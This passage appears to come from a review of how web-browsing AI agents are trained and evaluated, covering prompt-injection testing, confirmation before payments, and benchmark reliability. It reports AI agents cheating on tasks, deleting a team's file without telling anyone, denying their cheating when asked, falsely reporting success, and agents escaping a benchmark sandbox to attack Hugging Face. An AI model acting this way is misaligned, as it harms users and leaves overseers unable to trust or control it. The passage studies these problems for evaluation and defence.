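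Like any model trained with RL, the attacker needs some successes to learn from, so a strong agent may look secure only because the attacker in training was weak.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use forms of this training. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it trained an attacker by RL to find injections against the agent in its Atlas browser, then used the successful attacks to train the agent further. In November 2025, Anthropic described how it places injections in simulated web content during RL and rewards its Claude models for recognising and resisting them. Both companies combine this training with other defences, such as separate monitors, so the finished products' resistance can't be attributed to training alone.

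### What repeated attacks do to the figures

A test with a fixed list of attacks overstates the agent's resistance if the agent has trained on similar ones. Adaptive testing lets the attacker see the result of each attempt and try again, which is closer to what a real attacker would do.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public competitions of this kind. In one held with the UK's AI Security Institute, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts against 22 models acting as agents succeeded, or about 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, lists a rate of 2.8% for a competition in November 2026. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure progress, since the models and probably the targets differed. Attackers can also try to jailbreak a model directly, so the competitions cover more than hostile pages.

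Even if attacks rarely succeed on a single attempt, attackers who can keep trying may still succeed. The table applies the pass@k formula for independent attempts to the November results.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest to break (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 0.3% | 4% | 26% |
| Average of all attempts | 2.8% | 35% | 94% |
| Easiest to break (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | 11.4% | 84% | Nearly 100% |

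Only the first column is measured. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, which would raise the later figures. Some goals may also be much harder than others, which would lower them. The difference between columns is still large enough to explain much of the disagreement between published success rates. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a separate Gray Swan test of indirect prompt injection, attacks on Nemotron had a success rate of 94.3% with 15 attempts. Anyone comparing two agents needs to know how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could adapt.

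### Asking before irreversible steps

If an agent asks before paying, the user can stop a payment triggered by hidden text. The user can also catch ordinary mistakes, such as a booking for June instead of May.

Ordinary training does little to encourage such questions. Projects that train agents on live websites avoid payments for safety reasons, so their agents never reach the point where they should ask. Replicas such as WebHarbor's make bookings possible, but if the only criterion for success is that the booking exists, an agent that stops to ask and gets no reply earns a reward of 0, and RL would teach it to book without asking.

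OpenAI trained Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025, to ask for the user's approval before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. Microsoft's Fara-7B, a small web agent from November 2025, learned a similar rule by imitation. It learned to stop at "critical points", which its developers define as moments that need the user's personal data or consent. In the hotel task, the agent can filter the list without stopping, but it should stop before entering the guest's details or confirming the booking unless the user has already supplied the details and agreed to that room.

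In RL, a simulated user can answer the agent's questions. A simple reward would be

$$R = T - \mu U - \lambda N,$$

where $T$ is 1 for a completed task, $U$ is the number of irreversible steps that the agent took without approval, and $N$ is the number of needless questions. If the agent thinks a step needs approval with probability $q$, going ahead costs $\mu q$ on average and asking costs $\lambda(1-q)$. It should therefore ask whenever

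$$q > \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}.$$

With $\mu = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the agent asks when it is only 5% sure that a step needs approval. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 moves the threshold to 33%. The developer has to choose this balance based on how serious a mistake would be. Wrongly booking a non-refundable room may cost hundreds of euros, while a wrong filter takes one click to fix.

Needless questions add up because most steps are harmless. Suppose a session has 20 steps and only the last one needs approval. An agent that asks before 95% of the steps that need approval and 5% of harmless ones would ask, on average, 0.95 necessary questions per session and $19 \times 0.05 = 0.95$ needless ones. Half of its questions would be needless even though it classifies 95% of steps correctly. Users who face many needless questions may start approving everything without reading, including the step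 that needs their attention.

For the same reason, asking more often isn't always safer, so a test of confirmations should count both critical steps taken without asking and needless questions. The harness can also enforce approval by blocking a payment until the user agrees. This protects the user even if the model doesn't ask, but the harness has to detect that a button makes a payment, which is hard on an unfamiliar website.

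### False reports of success

A user who approves a booking still depends on the agent to report accurately what happened next. Training against a judge can reward a model for reporting success whether or not it succeeded. If the agent has detected that a booking failed, admitting this scores 0, while claiming success scores 1 if the judge accepts the claim. The false claim therefore never scores lower on average than the honest report, and with a judge that wrongly passes 10% of failures, it averages 0.1.

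A penalty for false claims can reverse this. If the judge passes a false claim with probability $f$ and the agent loses $k$ points whenever the judge catches one, the claim is worth $f - (1-f)k$. Honesty pays better when

$$k > \frac{f}{1-f}.$$

A penalty of just over 0.11 is enough when $f$ is 10%, but it must exceed 0.82 when $f$ is 45%, the lower bound that Rosset and colleagues measured for the original WebVoyager judge. A weaker judge therefore needs a larger penalty, which also hurts successful agents that the judge wrongly rejects. The calculation assumes that the agent knows it failed, but many false reports probably come from agents that stopped too early without checking. Penalising those reports should encourage checking.

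### Cheating in released models

Gray Swan's tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, these span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

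The table lists some of the rates that Gray Swan and Faisal give.

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be about as low as GPT-6.2 Sol's or about as high as Gemini 4 Neon's.

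These aren't rates for web browsing. The storage example involves software work, and neither Gray Swan's overview nor Faisal's article identifies a browser among the 11 environments. An agent has fewer opportunities to tamper with a scorer on a booking site than on a computer where it can edit files, but it has many other ways to cheat, such as reporting the first acceptable hotel as the cheapest without comparing prices. The rates are therefore a reason to test a browser agent built on one of these models, but they don't show how often it would cheat.

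In its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI, the government institute that took part in the 2025 competition, counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the task's permitted scope. The institute uses a model to check each session's reasoning and actions for violations, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in these tests cheated and that most wouldn't admit it when asked, so an agent's own account is poor evidence that it followed the rules.

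Cheating can also have consequences outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

Agents that are better at resisting hostile pages don't necessarily cheat less. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models but were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. This makes sense if developers train the two behaviours separately, since learning to ignore instructions planted in a page may not teach an agent to follow its user's rules when a shortcut is available.

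### Which stage deserves the credit or blame

RL rewards high scores, and Anthropic research from August 2026, which Faisal cites, found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This shows that training can lead to misconduct, but not how much of any released model's cheating rate resulted from such training, so the rates shouldn't be read as a measure of RL's effect.

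Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%. Opus 5.5 may have had better rewards in RL, more demonstrations of honest work, or training data that described the consequences of cheating. Changes in pre-training or general competence could also explain the difference, because a more capable model can complete more tasks without cheating. The published rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

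To attribute a change in behavior to one training stage, a developer would have to save the model just before and after that stage, then run both versions on the same scenarios with the same harness. Hahm and colleagues did this for SFT, so the table of harmful web tasks can separate lost refusals from new competence. The equivalent test for RL would start from the SFT checkpoint and train two agents on the same tasks, one with a reward for completion alone and the other with penalties for rule-breaking and false reports. Comparing both agents with the checkpoint would show whether RL itself or the choice of reward increased cheating.

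## How far the measurements can be trusted

Comparing an agent before and after a training stage works only if the measurement is precise enough to detect the difference. Most published results are average success rates on a few hundred tasks. These averages don't show whether an agent succeeds every time, and they depend heavily on the scorer and the software around the model.

### Average success and reliability

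Suppose an agent books the right hotel room in 70% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, pass@4, is $1-0.3^4$, or about 99%. The chance that all four succeed, pass^4, is $0.7^4$, or about 24%. Pass@4 suits a task such as finding a recipe, where the user can look at four answers and keep one. A company that sends someone to Lisbon four times a year needs all four bookings to be correct, so pass^4 is the more relevant measure.

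Real tasks depart from this calculation mainly because some are harder than others. The table shows three imaginary agents with the same average.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every task 70% of the time | 70% | 99% | 24% |
| Does half the tasks 95% of the time and half 45% of the time | 70% | 95% | 43% |
| Always does 70% of the tasks and never the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

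The last agent is the easiest to rely on, because its user can learn which tasks to give it. If attempts at the same task are independent, uneven difficulty can only raise pass^4 and lower pass@4. But attempts can fail from a shared cause, such as a site that blocks the browser all afternoon, and one attempt can make the next one fail by booking the last room.

To measure pass^k, researchers can run $n$ attempts at each task, count the $c$ successes, and average $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ over the tasks. The same runs also give pass@k, which Yang and colleagues report for OpenWebRL. On Online-Mind2Web, their agent had a success rate of 67% and a pass@4 above 90%. If the four attempts also averaged 67%, the agent could have completed anywhere from none to 59% of the tasks in all four attempts. Assuming independent attempts narrows the range to about 20% to 51%, which is still too wide to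 be of much use to a user.

In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran each WebArena task five times and reported both the average score and the score from the last run. They mainly studied agents that learn between attempts, but included one that doesn't. On the forum site, this agent averaged 39.6% over the five runs and scored 42.9% in the last, so a single run can differ from the average by about three points even when the agent hasn't changed.

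Success on a task also depends on how reliably the agent performs each step. *Back to Basics* breaks tasks into basic interactions, such as setting a filter or filling in a form, and tests ten small agents on them. On average, the agents completed 62% of the tasks with one interaction, and their success on tasks with $n$ interactions was close to $0.62^n$, which is about 38% for two interactions and 24% for three. Small gains in the reliability of each interaction can therefore produce large gains on long tasks.

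### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks people might give an agent. If an agent succeeds on a fraction $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of that success rate is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the 95% margin of error is roughly twice that.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Example score | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 28.2% | ±3.1 |
| WebVoyager, as used for OpenWebRL | 595 | 74.1% | ±3.5 |
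| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 67.0% | ±5.3 |
| WebArena-Lite | 165 | 44.8% | ±7.6 |
| DeepShop | 150 | 64.0% | ±7.7 |

OpenWebRL's rise from 47.0% to 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web during RL is far too large to be sampling error. Its lead over its 235-billion-parameter teacher on the same benchmark is 3.3 points, or ten tasks, which is within the margin of error of about 7.6 points for that difference. Its 7.7-point lead on WebVoyager is stronger evidence that it outperforms the teacher.

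On WebArena-Lite, the multi-turn GRPO agent scored 44.8% and WebRL scored 42.4%, a difference of four tasks. Because both agents were tested on the same tasks, a more precise comparison uses only the tasks where one succeeded and the other failed. Even if the GRPO agent solved every task that WebRL did and four more, two equally good agents would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight. If they disagreed on 30 tasks, with the GRPO agent solving 17 and WebRL 13, equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven well over half the time.

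Repeating the evaluation reduces the noise from the agent's randomness, but not the error from the choice of these 165 tasks. Error bars for these two sources of error don't cover differences between training runs. Most comparisons in this field train one agent per method, as *WebHarbor* did for lack of computing power, so their error bars apply to that agent and not to the method. An agent from a second run with a different random seed might score several points higher or lower.

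Choosing the best of several models by their scores on the reported benchmark biases the winner's score upward. If a team tested ten equally good checkpoints on Online-Mind2Web, with independent errors and a standard error of 2.7 points each, the best checkpoint would score about 4 points above its true success rate. The real bias is smaller because the checkpoints are tested on the same tasks. A team can avoid it by choosing on one set of tasks and reporting on another. Yang and colleagues tracked training on Online-Mind2Web and also reported their main result on it. If the tracked scores influenced any design choice, the 67% is slightly optimistic.

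Testing on live websites adds errors that no formula covers, because a shop can redesign its search page after one agent is tested and before the next. Teams also often copy baseline scores from earlier papers, so scores in the same table may come from tests run a year apart.

### One test, two scorers

*WebHarbor* includes a test of 306 tasks on its replica sites and scores each session in two ways. A verifier written for the task checks facts in the answer, the pages visited and the exact changes to the site's database, and it rejects sessions that changed anything unrelated. An AI agent judges the session against a written rubric and can inspect the database and the verifier's verdict.

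The table compares four versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model. The last column is an estimate based on the pass rates and the published agreement between the scorers.

| Agent | Passed by verifier (%) | Passed by judge (%) | Judge's passes that the verifier rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.7 | 24.5 | 20 |
| SFT checkpoint | 29.1 | 35.5 | 22 |
| RL on live sites | 19.7 | 25.7 | 28 |
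| RL on replicas | 30.0 | 41.5 | 30 |

RL on replicas improved the SFT checkpoint by 0.9 points (about three tasks) on the verifier's scores and by 6.0 points (about 18 tasks) on the judge's. The choice of scores therefore affects whether the training appears to have worked on this test.

The RL agents may have learned to look successful to judges. Both trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts, while the WebHarbor team recorded the verifier's results without training on them. The verifier rejected 30% of these two agents' judged successes, compared with 22% for the other two versions. This fits that explanation, but the percentages are based on roughly 37 and 24 sessions respectively, so the difference could be chance.

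The verifier could also be too strict. An agent that books the right room and leaves another hotel on the user's wishlist fails the verifier, but a judge may reasonably let it pass. RL on replicas taught the agent to make lasting changes, which the verifier checks most closely, so a more active agent could fail more sessions because of small side effects. People could settle much of the question by reading the 37 or so disputed sessions.

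The verifier and the judge do give similar results for the agent trained on live sites. Its score fell 9.4 points by the verifier and 9.8 by the judge, returning it roughly to the level of the untrained model. The drop measured by the verifier is 2.7 standard errors, and it matches the agent's decline on WebArena.

The test probably understates how often such scorers disagree. Before choosing the 306 tasks, the team ran five models on a larger pool and kept only tasks where the verifier and a judge agreed on most runs.

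### Scores that can't share a ranking

The harness can matter more than the model. *WebHarbor* also tested larger models on the 306 tasks with two harnesses. One was a browser harness like OpenWebRL's, and the other was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent to which the team added browser tools. These are the verifier's scores, in percent.

| Model | Browser harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4 | 1.0 |
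| GPT-5.5 | 26.9 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7 | 83.0 |

Switching harness raised GPT-5.5's score by 53 points. Qwen3.6 scored 10 points higher than GPT-5.5 in one harness and 22 points lower in the other, so neither harness's scores rank the models independently of the harness. The judge's scores for GPT-6 Astra, 95.4% and 95.7%, also reverse the order of its two harnesses, though by only 0.3 points.

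Step limits have a similar effect. In OpenWebRL's comparison table, Gemini 3 Flash averages 51.4% on the three live benchmarks with 30 steps and 61.9% with 100. Yang and colleagues gave their own agent 30 steps and many of its rivals 100, which makes its scores more impressive in this respect. Longer limits mostly give struggling agents more time. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that failed sessions by two small agents lasted 2.5 and 2.8 times as long as successful ones. However, the Gemini result shows that some sessions that look stuck at step 30 can still succeed.

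Exclusions can change a score even more. If sites block 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, as in WebHarbor's experiments, 186 of the 300 remain. An agent that completed 130 of them would score 43% if the blocked tasks counted as failures and 70% if they were excluded. The excluded tasks also differ from agent to agent. WebHarbor compared three agents that had only 139 valid tasks in common, so two Online-Mind2Web scores may be based on quite different tasks.

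Sometimes the scores being compared also come from different judges, as with the replica-trained agent's 7-point lead over the live-trained one on WebVoyager. The OpenWebRL evaluation used GPT-4o, while WebHarbor's used GPT-4.1, which also supplied the reward in training. The difference in judges, like the exclusions and changing sites, is a reason to doubt that the whole lead is real.

Self-hosted benchmarks avoid blocked pages, but their scorers change as well. WebArena-Verified, a revised scoring system for WebArena, inspects a complete log of the browser's network traffic and applies different checks to tasks that retrieve information, change something or navigate to a page. *Environment Maps* (Feng, Sharma and Maamari, 2026) compared it with checks written for each task in WebArena's original style. Those checks wrongly passed some sessions with badly formatted or invented answers, which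 the traffic log exposed.

With the new scorer, Feng and colleagues' basic agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 14.2% of WebArena tasks. Li and colleagues report 35.6% for a basic agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and inexpensive model. The harnesses differ, so these results don't establish that Gemini 2.5 Flash is the better web agent. Feng and colleagues' harness cut off long pages, which affected 24% of the pages on the store-management site.

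### Large gains without training

Giving an agent different information or memory can improve its score as much as some training does, without changing the model's weights. When a paper credits training for beating someone else's system, that difference could explain the result instead.

Feng and colleagues turned 179 recordings of people using WebArena's sites into maps that list each site's pages, available actions and common procedures. An agent that could consult these maps completed 28.2% of tasks, compared with 14.2% for the basic agent. An agent given only the raw recordings completed 23.3%. The recordings covered some of the test tasks, but the maps also raised success from 12.6% to 26.9% on tasks that no recording covered.

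*ColorBrowserAgent* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached 71.2% on WebArena with GPT-5, 52 written tips and a running summary of each session. People wrote the tips in less than a working day by studying the agent's failures, and each tip describes how a site works, not how to do a particular task. On WebArena-Lite, the full system scored 72.6%, about 11 points above a plain GPT-5 agent. Most of the score therefore came from the model, but 11 points is a large gain for a day's work.

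The tips came from failures on WebArena, so the WebArena score may be inflated. WebChoreArena, which has longer tasks on the same kinds of site, is a fairer test. The unchanged tips raised success there from 34.4% to 47.4%. They evidently help with new tasks, but this doesn't show that they would help on new sites.

Li and colleagues' method, JitRL, comes closer to RL. It stores each past action with a summary of the page and a score for what followed. When the agent reaches a similar page, the method looks up what happened before, estimates the advantage $\hat{A}$ of each candidate action, and adjusts the model's preference for it:

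$$z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta\,\hat{A}(s,a).$$

Here $z$ is the model's original score for the action, which is used to compute its probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly past experience counts. The adjustment multiplies an action's relative probability by $e^{\beta \hat{A}}$. This has the same form as the target policy in WebRL, but the adjustment happens while the agent runs. If clicking "Catalog" has repeatedly failed to lead to customer reviews, the agent becomes less likely to click it.

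In the headline comparison on WebArena-Lite, JitRL scored 60.0% and WebRL scored 46.1%. But JitRL used Gemini 2.5 Flash, WebRL used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and JitRL's score is for its fifth attempt at each test task. In a more even comparison in the paper's appendix, both methods use the same Llama model and training tasks, and neither learns from the test tasks.

| Method, with Llama 3.1 70B | WebArena-Lite (%) | Cost |
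|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.7 | – |
| SFT | 23.0 | $640 |
| JitRL | 40.9 | $200 |
| WebRL | 46.1 | $9,900 |

In this comparison, RL completed about nine more tasks than memory without weight updates, a gap small enough to be chance. Memory gained 28 points, compared with WebRL's 33, at about 2% of the cost. A team that only needs an agent for a few known sites may well prefer memory.

Training methods can also look weak because nobody tuned them. On Zork 1, a text adventure, Li and colleagues first report an average of 16.2 points for GRPO and 42.1 for JitRL with the same model. After they tried other batch sizes and learning rates, the best GRPO run averaged 40.7, which removed most of JitRL's lead. Judging by its settings, though, that run used about 3,200 games, while JitRL used 50.

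Whether training helps can even depend on the harness. *Back to Basics* fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on short demonstrations of single interactions. On its own, the trained model scored 32.8% on WebVoyager, down from 45.5% before training, because it tended to stop too early. The paper then added a planner, an untrained copy of the model that splits a task into short instructions. With the planner, the untrained agent scored 59.9% and the trained one scored 65.5%. Training therefore lowered the score by 12.7 points without the planner and raised it by 5.6 points with it.

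These results weaken claims that a trained agent beats other systems because of its training, though they don't undermine comparisons that hold the harness fixed, such as OpenWebRL before and after RL. It would also help to know how much RL adds to an agent that already has good site notes and a memory, since these may fix the same mistakes as RL.

### What 100 failures looked like

Success rates also don't show why agents fail. Yang and colleagues read 100 failed Online-Mind2Web sessions from several OpenWebRL checkpoints and sorted them by cause.

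| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Access and environment problems | 51 |
| Reasoning and missing knowledge | 27 |
| Misreading the page or clicking the wrong thing | 13 |
| Unclear tasks and judging errors | 9 |

In the largest group, pages failed to load, sites refused access or a CAPTCHA blocked the agent, usually after it had taken a sensible action. These sessions ran without the paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps connections stable, but the 67% result used it. The 51% therefore doesn't describe the failures behind the 67% score, where blocking was presumably less common. With only 100 sessions, the 51% also has a margin of error of about 10 points.

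In the reasoning failures, the agent often met most of the user's conditions but overlooked one, such as a size or price limit. In the hotel example, it would find a double room on the right dates for under €150, but the room wouldn't be refundable. Interaction errors included clicking the element next to the right one and not noticing that a filter hadn't applied. These errors were more likely when the agent issued several actions before looking at the page again, a feature that makes OpenWebRL faster.

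Only a small part of the last group were successful sessions that the judge had marked as failures. Yang and colleagues read only sessions that the judge had marked as failures, so their sample can't show how many of the reported successes were real.
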